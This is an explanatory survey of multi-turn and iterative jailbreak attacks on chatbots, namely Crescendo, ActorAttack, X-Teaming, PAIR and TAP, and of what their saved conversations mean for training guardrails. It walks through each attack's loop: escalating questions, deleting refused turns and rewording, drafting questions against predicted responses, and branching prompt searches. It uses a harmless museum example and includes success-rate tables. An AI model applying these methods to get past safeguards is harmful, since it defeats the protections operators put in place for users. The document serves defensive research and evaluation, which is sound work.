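# Response-dependent and pre-scripted multi-turn jailbreaks, and the guardrail training data each requires

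## Multi-turn jailbreaks, guardrails and the question of who wrote what

Companies that run chatbots on large language models (LLMs) limit what the models will produce. They train the models to decline requests for things like malware or weapons instructions, and many also put separate filters around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these limits. Some jailbreaks fit in a single message, while a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over a conversation in which each message can look innocent on its own. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual course of these attacks in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing them. Early messages set up a harmless frame and get the model cooperating, and the real goal appears only later. Many safety mechanisms work best when one message states the harmful intent openly, which these attacks avoid.

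Developers save multi-turn jailbreak conversations and train defences on them. These conversations all alternate user messages with model responses, but they were written in different ways. In some, a person or an attacking program wrote each message after reading the model's last response. In others, all the user messages were written before the model responded, and sometimes the attacker made up the model's responses too. How a conversation was written affects whether the saved responses still fit the saved messages when a developer wants to use them for a different model.

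### The conversation in symbols

The target model is the LLM that an attacker tries to make produce forbidden content. One user message together with the target's response to it makes a turn, and the full record of the turns, in order, is the transcript. Zhang and colleagues write turn t as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where M is the target model, q_t the user's message, r_t the response, and H_{t-1} the history, meaning every earlier message paired with its response. At the first turn the history is empty. From the second turn on, the target's own earlier responses are part of its input. A change in r_1 can therefore change r_2 and everything after it, even if the user sends exactly the same words. Chance adds to this, since chatbots normally pick each word partly at random and can answer the same input in two ways.

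As a harmless example, suppose a museum has told its guide bot not to reveal that the prize in the children's treasure hunt is in the clock room. A visitor asks which rooms children like best, and the bot names the clock room and the armour hall. The visitor then asks which of those has the better hiding places. The bot processes this second question with the first exchange in its context. If it had named other rooms, such as the dinosaur gallery, the same question would have referred to those instead.

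Zhang and colleagues give their attackers the same access as the museum visitor, who cannot look inside the bot. Researchers call this black-box access. The attacker can send and read text but cannot see the model's parameters, internal states, safety classifiers or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, where the museum would have put its rule about the treasure hunt).

### Counting successes

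A judge decides whether a response gave the attacker the forbidden content. In most of this research, the judge is a language model. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines the judge as a function that takes a response and a harmful goal and returns true or false.

The attack success rate (ASR) follows from the judge's rulings. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour y, an attack method g and a target f as

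$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\, y)$$

The method g generates N test cases x_i, the target answers each one with T tokens (words or pieces of words), and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Papers on multi-turn attacks commonly report a simpler figure, the share of test behaviours on which the attack succeeded.

The behaviours often come from HarmBench too. It has 510, 400 in text and 110 with images, and all describe things that most people would not want a public chatbot to do, from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and 410 for testing, and they forbid tuning on the test set. Multi-turn studies tend to use only 159 of the test set's 320 text behaviours, the short, self-contained requests labelled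 "standard".

ASR can change with evaluation choices that have little to do with the attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under older scoring methods, the limit on how many tokens the target may generate could shift ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed that limit at 512. They also tested classifiers on difficult cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies, and many classifiers from earlier papers failed. HarmBench's own classifier agrees with human judgements about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

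Different judges can produce very different ASRs for the same attack. Zhang and colleagues ran Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that escalates in small steps, against GPT-4o and measured an ASR of 86.8% with the attack's own judge. When they required three judges to agree, the ASR fell to 17.6%. For Crescendo, an attack that builds each message on the target's last response, the same requirement lowered the ASR by only about nine percentage points.

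ASR also depends on the number of attempts allowed. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated attacker, uses ASR@1 for one attempt per behaviour and ASR@N when one success in N attempts is enough. Both count only the target's final response. If a success at any of the first ten turns counts, the ASR of one attack that always sends seven planned messages rises from 73.0% to 92.5% against the same target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the attempt budget, the evaluator and the defence setting. ASRs from different papers are rarely comparable without details of all four.

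### Guardrails and refusal training

A guardrail model is a separate classifier that labels messages, responses or whole conversations as safe or unsafe. It does not alter the target model, but if it blocks something, the user sees a stock refusal instead of the response. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, a jailbreak of a guarded system succeeds only if the judge rates the response harmful and the guardrail lets the exchange through.

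Guardrails differ in what they read. Some check the user's message before it reaches the target, and some check the response before it reaches the user. Wang and colleagues also separate guardrails that assess one message or response at a time from those that take in the whole session. Anthropic has built several of these variants. Its earlier system paired a classifier for incoming messages with another that read only the model's output, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the input that led to it. Output that looks harmless in isolation can be plainly harmful next to the question. In tests by human attackers the pair let through 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier 2 in 226,000, a bit less than half the rate. (The two systems guarded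 different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this matters much.)

The main division in training data depends on whether a guardrail reads the responses. A user-turn-only guardrail reads only the user's messages, so it can learn from a list of user messages with a single label. A transcript guardrail reads both sides, so its training examples must also include responses, which a person or a program has to write. What a classifier reads depends partly on how developers use it. Zhang and colleagues describe the early guard models Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as judging each query and response without the surrounding conversation, but Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tunes models from both families on full conversations and also on user turns alone.

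Two numbers describe how well a guardrail does. In Kim's notation they are

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the guardrail flags, or TP / (TP + FN), where TP (true positives) counts those it flags and FN (false negatives) counts those it misses. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe conversations that it flags, or FP / (FP + TN), where FP (false positives) counts those it flags and TN (true negatives) counts those it lets pass.

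Neither recall nor FPR means much without the other, because a guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall. And since attacks are rare, even a guardrail with a small FPR can flag more innocent conversations than attacks. Suppose 10 conversations in 10,000 are attacks. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% FPR catches 9 of them and interrupts about 100 innocent users. This is why Cunningham and colleagues emphasize a flag rate of 0.05% on real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier system.

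In refusal training, developers fine-tune the target model itself, continuing its training on chosen examples until it declines or redirects harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues class this as a model-level defence and filters as system-level defences, and they recommend using both. A guardrail learns from a transcript how to label text, whereas the target learns what to write next given the conversation so far. An example for refusal training must therefore contain a response worth imitating, but a saved jailbreak typically ends with a harmful one.

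### Would the next message have changed?

One question sorts the attacks. Had the target answered differently, would the next user message have been different?

An attack is response-dependent if the attacker writes at least one message after reading a response. The museum visitor who asks about the clock room after the bot mentions it is doing this. If the bot had talked about dinosaurs, the visitor would have asked about them instead.

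An attack is pre-scripted if the wording of its questions does not depend on the bot's responses. Suppose another visitor arrives with four questions on a card and asks them in order, regardless of how the bot replies. The bot's responses still depend on the conversation, as the formula requires. The visitor may stop early because the bot has revealed the answer, but the attack is still pre-scripted because stopping early doesn't change the wording of the questions.

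In a fabricated dialogue, the attacker also writes the assistant's lines. A third visitor writes out a whole conversation at home, in which a guide bot cheerfully gives away the answers to other treasure hunts, and pastes it in ahead of the real question. No model wrote the "responses" in the pasted part, and the real bot contributes only what comes after them. The messages pass the same test as the card of questions, since nothing the bot does can alter them, but the two cases differ in who wrote the responses.

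### Three pairs of words for nearly one line

Researchers made this distinction three times in 2026, using different terms for different purposes. In January, Kim introduced "response-dependent" and "pre-scripted" while working out the cost of building training data for guardrails. A pre-scripted attack may come without responses, so a developer who wants full transcripts must generate them. In May, Zhang and colleagues separated "offline" from "online" prompt generation to distinguish good planning from good reactions. In October, Feng and colleagues contrasted "static" with "interactive" attackers to show where their own attacker fits among competing ones.

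The formulas are nearly the same. An offline generator takes a strategy and a harmful goal and produces the full list of messages, while an online generator also takes the conversation so far. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' static attacker draws every message from the goal alone, while their interactive attacker also uses the target's earlier responses. Each pair differs in whether the responses r_1, r_2 and so on are used to generate the next message q.

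Yet the labels clash once the papers apply them to particular attacks. A dash marks an attack that a paper does not sort.

| Attack | Kim | Zhang and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | response-dependent | online | interactive |
| X-Teaming | – | online | interactive |
| ActorAttack | response-dependent | offline | static, with revision switched off |
| Chain of Attack | – | offline | interactive |
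| Foot-in-the-Door | – | offline | interactive |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | pre-scripted | – | – |

Researchers disagree on how to classify attacks that start with a plan and then depart from it. Chain of Attack drafts its messages in advance, but an attacking model rewrites a message when the conversation stalls. Foot-in-the-Door also drafts a sequence, and may insert a gentler step after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues call both offline because they treat the first draft and the later repair as separate components of an attack. Feng and colleagues call both interactive because the attacker settles the wording of a message only after the previous response has arrived. ActorAttack, which plans its questions around people and things connected with the goal, reads the responses only when its revision step is on. Feng and colleagues switched that step off for their comparison, which made the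 attack static.

For anyone who wants to reuse the data, the better criterion is when the final wording was settled, which also matches the sorting question. A planned attack that would have changed its next message after a refusal is response-dependent, even if the target never refused and every drafted message was sent unchanged. The transcript of that run would look just like a script. MHJ, a collection of human-written jailbreaks and Kim's other example of pre-scripted material, is hard to classify for a similar reason, because a file of user turns does not show whether the people who wrote them were reading a model's responses as they wrote. Sorting a saved attack correctly requires a record of how its messages were produced and which settings the attacker used.

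## Attacks that write each message from the last response

Crescendo is the clearest example of a response-dependent attack. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, based it on the observation that language models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they have written themselves. A model that would refuse a direct request for forbidden content may still add a little about something it has just mentioned. If the attacker keeps asking for a little more, the model writes most of the context that leads to the forbidden content, and none of the attacker's messages has to look objectionable.

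### The Crescendo loop

Suppose a program is attacking a museum's guide bot to find out where the treasure-hunt prize is. It first asks which rooms children like, and the bot names the clock room and the armour hall. The program then asks which of those has the better hiding places, but the bot replies that it can't discuss the treasure hunt. The program deletes that question from the conversation and asks what there is to see in the clock room. The bot describes some tall clocks and a cupboard under the stairs, and the program asks about the cupboard next.

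Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand and then wrote a program, Crescendomation, that does the same thing automatically:

1. An attacking model (GPT-4 in their experiments) receives the goal, instructions with examples of successful attacks, a log of its earlier questions, and the target's latest response. It summarizes that response for the log and writes the next question.
2. The program adds the question to the target's history, and the target responds.
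3. A "refusal judge" checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program deletes the question from the target's history and the attacking model tries another. The attacker's own log keeps the failed question, marked as refused or filtered. The program allows ten of these retries in a run.
4. If the target did respond, the response joins the history and a judge scores it, giving a verdict, a percentage and a reason. Another judge then checks the reason, because GPT-4 sometimes agreed that a response had done the task and still wouldn't call it a success, on the grounds that the task broke its safety rules.
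5. The score goes back to the attacking model and the loop begins again, for up to ten rounds.

The attack is response-dependent because every new question uses the target's latest response as an input. To examine how much the attack gains from the target's own words, Russinovich and colleagues tested a three-message attack on Llama 2 70B with a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word. This model usually starts a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so they used the probabilities of those two openings to estimate failure and success. The final request had an estimated 99.9% probability of success after both earlier messages, but 17.3% without the first message. The final request referred to the swear word only as "it", and when the researchers specified the word, the probability fell below 1%.

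The drop is large for one changed word, but it comes from a single conversation with a single model. The "it" also referred back to the user's own previous message, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the target's words. A follow-up test comes closer to isolating it. The researchers cut the target's last response down to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of success rose as the response grew, except where a sentence said the word was controversial. It still rose when they removed the most influential sentence. The effect seems to have come from the accumulated response, and a more guarded response would probably have had less effect.

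### Crescendo's results in 2024

Russinovich and colleagues' main test used 50 tasks from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, with ten runs per task and GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. On average, 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and 98% of tasks succeeded in at least one of the ten runs. Against Gemini Pro, the average was 82.6%, and every task succeeded at least once. The next-best attack against GPT-4 was PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt over many attempts and averaged 40.0%. The next-best attack against Gemini Pro drafts all its questions at once and averaged 42.4%.

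The abstract describes Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as "29-61% higher performance", but Crescendo's average score is 16 to 34 percentage points above the other attacks' averages. The abstract's percentages match those gaps divided by Crescendo's own average.

The manual runs succeeded even more often. The researchers tried ten tasks on each of seven chat systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with at most four attempts per task, and failed on one of the 70 combinations. In two of the successes, a filter caught the finished output, so the researchers used a version without the filter to confirm that the model itself had complied.

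These figures are for models that are now several generations old, and the attack has done much worse on at least one later model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo on HarmBench's standard behaviours, its ASR was 74.2% against GPT-4o and 24.1% against GPT-5.

### ActorAttack rehearses the conversation first

An attacker can also plan the whole conversation and consult the target's responses only when something goes wrong. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced an attack that works this way, ActorAttack, in *Derail Yourself* and later renamed it ActorBreaker. The name comes from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people, objects and institutions as "actors" that influence one another.

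The attacking model first lists actors connected with the goal. Ren and colleagues give it six categories, for actors that create, carry out, spread, receive, facilitate or regulate the thing in question. An actor can be a person, a book or a social movement. For the treasure hunt, the list might include the clockmaker whose work hangs in the clock room, the caretaker who hides the prize and the leaflet that advertises the hunt. The model picks one, say the clockmaker, and plans a chain of topics that leads from him to the prize.

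Next comes what Ren and colleagues call self-talk. The attacking model writes a question, predicts how a chatbot would respond, and writes the next question as if it had received that response. With a hat to mark a prediction, each question is drawn as

$$q_i \sim p(q_i \mid s, q_1, \hat r_1, \ldots, q_{i-1}, \hat r_{i-1};\, \theta)$$

where s contains the goal, the chosen actor and the planned chain, and θ stands for the attacking model's parameters. Crescendo also conditions each question on the conversation so far, but its conversation contains the target's real responses. Here the same attacking model has made up every r̂. Ren and colleagues justify the substitution by supposing that LLMs learn from similar data and so respond to the same question in similar ways. If that is right, a single draft should work on many targets.

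The attacker contacts the target only after drafting the questions, then sends them in order. A judge based on GPT-4 checks each of the target's responses for refusals and for signs that the target doesn't know the actor. If the target doesn't know the actor, the attacker starts a new conversation about a different one. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the question, rewrites it in milder words and sends it again.

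Ren and colleagues say this step corrects mismatches between predicted and real responses, but it catches only refusals and claims of ignorance. If the attacker expected the bot to say that the clockmaker's best work hangs in the clock room, and the bot talks about his childhood instead, the attacker still sends the next question as drafted, even if it asks about "that room".

In the main experiments, ActorAttack tried three actors per goal with up to five questions each, and success required the top score of 5 from a GPT-4o judge. The planning seems to matter more than the live changes, since ActorAttack kept most of its success when Ren and colleagues switched those changes off. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that removing the planned chains cut ActorAttack's success substantially on every target, while adding more paths to the same goal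 brought diminishing gains.

The draft also depends on an attacking model that will write it. *Siren* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025), a paper on training a model to carry out attacks, reports that ActorAttack failed with GPT-4o as the attacking model because GPT-4o refused to produce the questions. Russinovich and colleagues warn of the same problem for Crescendo. A safer attacking model may therefore yield fewer such conversations for training data.

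### X-Teaming plans and then adapts

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is planned in advance but written message by message during the conversation. A planning model drafts up to 50 plans for a goal, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and a rough outline of the conversation. An attacking model then writes each message using the plan, the conversation so far and the scores, from 1 to 5, that a "verifier" has given the target's responses. If a response scores lower than the one before it, another component rewrites the message that prompted it, up to four times in the standard set-up. If the plan runs out before the attack succeeds, the planning model extends it, within a limit of seven turns.

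Rahman and colleagues reported that X-Teaming had attack success rates of 94.3% against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3 on HarmBench. With its rewriting component switched off, X-Teaming would still depend on the target's responses, because the attacking model would read each one before writing the next message. ActorAttack becomes a script without its live changes, because it no longer includes that step.

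### Is ActorAttack response-dependent?

Kim, Zhang and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues classify ActorAttack differently, partly because Feng and colleagues ran it with its live changes turned off. Zhang and colleagues apply the label "offline" only to the draft. They list the attack's prompt refinement as "response-driven" and its flow control, the rule for when to retry or restart, as "refusal-guided".

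Other papers also disagree about how much ActorAttack adapts to the target's responses. *GRAF* (2025), which introduces a rival attack, describes ActorAttack as refining its questions after a rejection, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) says it adjusts its path dynamically. By contrast, Zhao and Zhang group ActorAttack with Crescendo as attacks that send pre-scheduled queries one after another, with "limited adaptability" to what the target says.

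Most of these descriptions of ActorAttack are defensible because they concern different parts or settings of the attack. Zhao and Zhang are right that it sends most questions as planned, but they don't mention the rewriting after refusals.

Zhao and Zhang are mistaken about Crescendo, whose published algorithm passes the target's last response to the attacking model before every new question. Only the hand-written examples in the attacking model's instructions stay fixed. Ren and colleagues also criticize these examples, because they make separate runs resemble each other. That criticism is fair, but using fixed examples doesn't make the questions a script. Zhao and Zhang also distinguish attacking models used without further training from ones trained on a target's responses, and by that standard Crescendo does belong with ActorAttack.

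Researchers who introduce a new attack have an incentive to make older ones sound rigid. Rahman and colleagues write that Crescendo relies on fixed seeds and ActorAttack on constrained patterns. A year later, *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) in turn described X-Teaming as confined by predefined actions and human assumptions. The published algorithms are a better guide to how rigid each attack is than these remarks, and they show that the attacks differ in degree.

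| Attack and setting | What the target's responses can change |
|---|---|
| ActorAttack, live changes off | When the attack stops |
| ActorAttack, live changes on | Also the wording of a refused question, and the choice of actor |
| X-Teaming | Every message after the opening, within a plan that can itself grow |
| Crescendo | Every message after the opening |

How much an attack depends on responses therefore varies with its configuration, and the attack's name isn't enough to determine it. In Ren and colleagues' later algorithm, the model that triggers the changes is optional. Two developers can both truthfully say that they generated their data with ActorBreaker when only one of them has a set of scripts.

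How much the messages depend on the target's responses can also vary within a conversation. If the target refused the third of five questions, the saved conversation contains four questions drafted in advance and one rewritten for that target. A single label for the whole dataset hides this difference, so for reuse it would help to record whether each message's final wording came before or after the target's previous response.

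### What a saved conversation contains

Teams that develop attacks, including the ActorAttack and X-Teaming teams, often publish the resulting conversations as training data. A saved Crescendo conversation includes the target's real responses, and many of the user's messages make sense only alongside them. For example, "the first room you mentioned" refers to nothing if the target's response named no rooms.

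Russinovich and colleagues recognized that datasets are a problem because later turns depend on what a particular model said. They recommend using Crescendomation itself to test and train models against multi-turn attacks. That amounts to an attack re-run, in which the attacker starts a new conversation with the model being tested or trained, and both sides of the conversation change.

In a saved ActorAttack conversation, the questions match the responses less closely, because the attacking model wrote them for responses it had predicted, while the file contains the responses the target actually gave. The predictions aren't saved, so a reader can't tell where the two differed. The questions may be easier to reuse on another model because they never depended on one model's exact words.

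The responses also contain much of the evidence of an attack. Ren and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to estimate how likely the user's messages were to be unsafe. ActorAttack's questions scored far below the plain harmful requests and also below Crescendo's questions. Chain of Attack's messages eventually scored lower still, but only because the conversations had drifted away from the harmful goal. A low score on the user's messages can therefore mean that the attack is well hidden or that the conversation is no longer pursuing the harmful goal.

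### The missing refusals

Crescendo and ActorAttack both delete a refused question from the target's history before trying again, so the saved conversation goes straight from the last accepted response to the reworded question. In the museum example, the file would not show that the bot had declined to discuss the treasure hunt.

ActorAttack's output omits whole abandoned conversations as well as individual turns, because the attack starts with an empty history when it switches to a new actor. Ren and colleagues counted an average of 8.7 exchanges with the target per harmful goal, including unsuccessful tries, although a single ActorAttack conversation has at most five questions. The average for Crescendo was 11.8. A developer who receives just the final conversation gets only some of these exchanges.

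Crescendomation treats a triggered content filter like a refusal, so if the target already had a guardrail, it deletes the turns that the guardrail caught. The remaining turns are useful for training because the existing defences missed them, but they are a poor measure of how often those defences worked.

Attack conversations that contain no refusals could also mislead a guardrail trained on them. A user who is refused, rewords the request and is refused again is behaving suspiciously, but a guardrail can't learn to notice this pattern from such conversations. If the safe conversations in the same training set include a few refusals, the guardrail might even learn to treat a refusal as a sign that a conversation is safe.

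Some refusals stay in the history because both algorithms limit the number of retries. Once the attacker has used them up, the next refusal enters the history like any other response. Crescendo's attacker log also keeps the refused questions and marks them, but it stores only summaries of the target's responses, so it can't replace the missing turns. The safest course is to save every request and response as it happens, separately from the history that the attack edits.

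### Would a guardrail in a chat product see the same conversation?

Ordinary users can also delete a refused turn. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to editing or regenerating a message in ChatGPT. In their manual runs, they usually edited and resubmitted the question when ChatGPT or Gemini refused, and they started a new chat if a product had no editing function. Programs that call a model through an API commonly send the whole conversation with each request, so they can leave out any part of it.

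A transcript without refusals can therefore be a realistic record of what the target had in its context. Whether a guardrail receives the same text depends on what the operator passes to it. If the operator checks every request and supplies the current version of the conversation each time, the guardrail receives the refused question once, when the user first sends it, and each rewording is another chance to catch the attack. The next request no longer includes the refused question, so the guardrail's input then matches the saved transcript. An operator who keeps edited-out messages could supply those as well, but the saved data doesn't contain conversations of that kind.

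The mismatch is larger when the user can't or doesn't edit, and continues the conversation after the refusal. The refusal is then part of the context for the target's next response. In the swear-word experiment, a single sentence of caution interrupted the rise in the probability of success. An outright refusal would probably have a stronger effect, so the target might keep refusing, or the attacker might need a different approach. The saved conversation shows an approach that worked on a target with no refusal in its context.

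For the same reason, a developer can't make the data realistic by pasting the refused turns back in. The target wrote its later responses with no refusals in its context, so it would have to respond again with them in place. In a Crescendo conversation, the attacker would also have to run again, because its questions depend on the target's responses.

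## Attacks that rewrite one prompt over many attempts

An attacking program can read every response without holding a conversation with the target. The program sends a prompt, reads the response, and opens a new chat to try a better prompt.

Suppose such a program asks the museum's guide bot where the treasure-hunt prize is, and the bot declines. In response, the program opens a new chat and asks for a bedtime story about a child who finds the prize. The bot sets its story in "a room full of wonders", so the program opens a third chat and asks for a story that names the room. The bot has no memory of the earlier chats, so if the third prompt works, anyone can send it to the bot as the only message in a chat.

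### PAIR keeps a record of its failures

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced an attack of this kind called PAIR, for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model, which knows the goal, writes a prompt.
2. The target responds to it.
3. A judge decides whether the response gives the attacker the forbidden content. If it does, the search ends.
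4. Otherwise the prompt, the response and the score go into the attacking model's record. The model reads the record, writes a short note on what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

PAIR normally runs 30 of these searches in parallel, with three attempts in each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per goal. Chao and colleagues kept the searches short because the attack succeeded most often on the first or second attempt. In searches of more than 50 attempts, the attacking model got stuck in a loop and did worse.

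### TAP adds branches and a filter

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). At each step, TAP's attacking model writes four variations of each prompt instead of one. An evaluating model removes any variation that is no longer a request for the original content, sends the rest to the target, and scores the responses. If none succeeds, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, each with its own record of earlier attempts, and branches from them. With a limit of ten rounds, a search could send up to 400 prompts, but the average was below 30 against most targets.

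PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per step and no removal. Mehrotra and colleagues tested what branching and the off-topic filter each contribute by turning them off one at a time against GPT-4 Turbo. The full attack succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 prompts. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even with 40 tries at each request. Without the off-topic filter, it succeeded on 72% and sent more than twice as many prompts.

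The next table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. All the targets are models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

| Target | PAIR, run by Chao and colleagues | PAIR, run by Mehrotra and colleagues | TAP, run by Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 56% | 76% |
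| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | – | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 24% | 60% |

The last two columns can be compared with each other, but not with the first. Chao and colleagues used 100 requests and chose Llama Guard as the judge because it seldom labeled a harmless response a jailbreak. But it missed 47% of the responses that human annotators considered jailbreaks, so the paper's figures are probably too low. Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 requests and GPT-4 as the judge, which counted 13% of failures as successes.

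### The target never sees the earlier attempts

PAIR's attacking model uses the full record of the search, but Chao and colleagues write that the target "responds without context or history". In the attacking model's instructions, they also tell it that the target receives only the latest prompt. TAP's published algorithm and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, both write the target's response as a function of one prompt.

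In the notation for conversations, with k now counting attempts instead of turns, the loop is

$$q_k \sim A(g, q_1, r_1, s_1, \ldots, q_{k-1}, r_{k-1}, s_{k-1}) \qquad r_k = M(q_k \mid \varnothing)$$

where A is the attacking model, g the goal, s the judge's score and ∅ an empty history. (In TAP, the record contains only the attempts on the prompt's own branch.) Crescendo's target has a growing history on the right-hand side of that second formula. Here the history stays empty however long the search runs, and all the back-and-forth is between the attacking model and its own record.

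PAIR's chat history belongs to the attacking model, though the papers' wording makes this easy to miss. The project page for *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* describes PAIR as "accumulating previous attempts and responses in the chat history", and Kim quotes nearly the same words when he classes PAIR as a response-dependent way of building multi-turn attacks. However, Chao and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work, and Kim's own review of earlier research puts PAIR among single-turn attacks.

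### Dependence in the search and dependence in the transcript

Kim groups PAIR and TAP with Crescendo and ActorAttack. This grouping is right about how the attacks work, because PAIR and TAP also write prompts after reading the target's responses, but it is misleading as a guide to the training data. A Crescendo transcript contains the responses that its messages refer to, whereas a successful PAIR search produces a single prompt, and the responses that influenced its wording are in other conversations.

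Kim writes that responses from response-dependent attacks may need regenerating when a developer adapts the attack to another target, needs a particular chat format, or builds a guardrail from a different model family. In a Crescendo conversation, a regenerated response may no longer fit the next message. With PAIR, no message follows the response, so a developer can send the prompt once to a new model and get a coherent exchange, though the new model may well refuse.

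Both published algorithms return only the successful prompt, not the response that satisfied the judge, so a developer who wants full exchanges has to save the responses separately or generate new ones.

Even the search depends less on responses than Kim's label suggests. The attacking model writes the first prompt of each PAIR search before it sees any response from the target. If that prompt succeeds, the target's response ends the search without affecting the prompt's wording. The prompt is therefore pre-scripted if prompts are classified by when their final wording was settled.

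Other researchers use labels that avoid confusion with multi-turn attacks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of methods for testing LLMs, calls PAIR and TAP "iterative", and *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a paper on a defence, calls them "model-aware". Both terms describe the search, not the number of turns in the resulting attack.

### The prompts that worked

The successful prompts are convenient training data for a guardrail that takes only user turns as input, because each prompt is complete without a response. The label doesn't depend on which model the attacker targeted, since a disguised request for malware is still a request for malware even if another model refuses it.

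However, a collection of such prompts can be less varied than its size suggests. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of the first prompts in PAIR's parallel searches followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every search begins with the same instructions. Those instructions come in three versions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and the role-play version produced 82 of PAIR's 88 successful jailbreaks against Vicuna. A guardrail trained on those prompts might learn to flag role-play in general, and so interrupt people writing fiction.

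Anthropic had a similar problem with another kind of automated attack, long conversations that a model planned and then filled in. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its earlier pair of classifiers, reports that training on all the attacks that met the success criteria produced classifiers that often flagged harmless prompts. The researchers therefore filtered the attacks and could add nearly as many harmless questions about the same dangerous topics. Together the attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. PAIR's prompts probably need harmless counterparts too, including innocent role-play.

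### The attempts that failed

A search also produces many failed prompts. Chao and colleagues' successful searches against GPT-4 Turbo took 23.7 prompts on average, so each prompt in the final dataset followed about 23 failed ones, each sent in a separate conversation.

Some of these can be used individually, because a failed prompt that still asks for the forbidden content is as good an example of an unsafe message as a successful one. But a developer can't label every failure unsafe, because most of the prompts that PAIR's attacking model wrote in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests had drifted off the topic. In the museum example, the program might end up asking for a story about clocks. TAP's filter can do the first round of sorting, although the prompts it removes never reach the target and so have no responses.

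The series of attempts is also evidence, because it shows the repeated rewording after refusals that saved Crescendo conversations leave out. But each conversation contains only one prompt and one response, so a guardrail that reads each conversation separately can't detect the series. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* argues more generally that what a monitor can observe determines where harmful intent becomes detectable, and some attacks show it only across linked sessions. PAIR is a milder case because a guardrail has some chance of catching each on-topic attempt by itself. But the attacker needs only one prompt to get through, and blocking the others doesn't stop the search unless the operator connects them.

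Connecting the attempts is difficult when the attacker can change accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor that links requests in traffic that can't be traced to a sender. The monitor targets a different attack, which splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, so its results don't show how well it would detect PAIR. They do show that linking requests can cause many false alarms. One rival monitor in the comparison wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, a rate the paper considers unusable in practice. Reworded versions of one request should be easier to match than scattered pieces of a task, but a monitor would still have to tell an attacker from a frustrated user who keeps rephrasing an innocent question.

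### Will a saved prompt work on another model?

A prompt transfers if it was found against one model and also succeeds against another. Both research teams tested this by sending prompts that had worked on one model, unchanged, to other models. The percentages below are shares of the prompts that had worked on the original model.

| Found against | Sent to | PAIR, Chao and colleagues | PAIR, Mehrotra and colleagues | TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues |
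|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Vicuna 13B | 71% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro | 44% | 55% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | – | 32% | 14% |
| Vicuna 13B | GPT-4 Turbo | 27% | 23% | 33% |
| Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 17% | 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | 1% | 0% | 0% |

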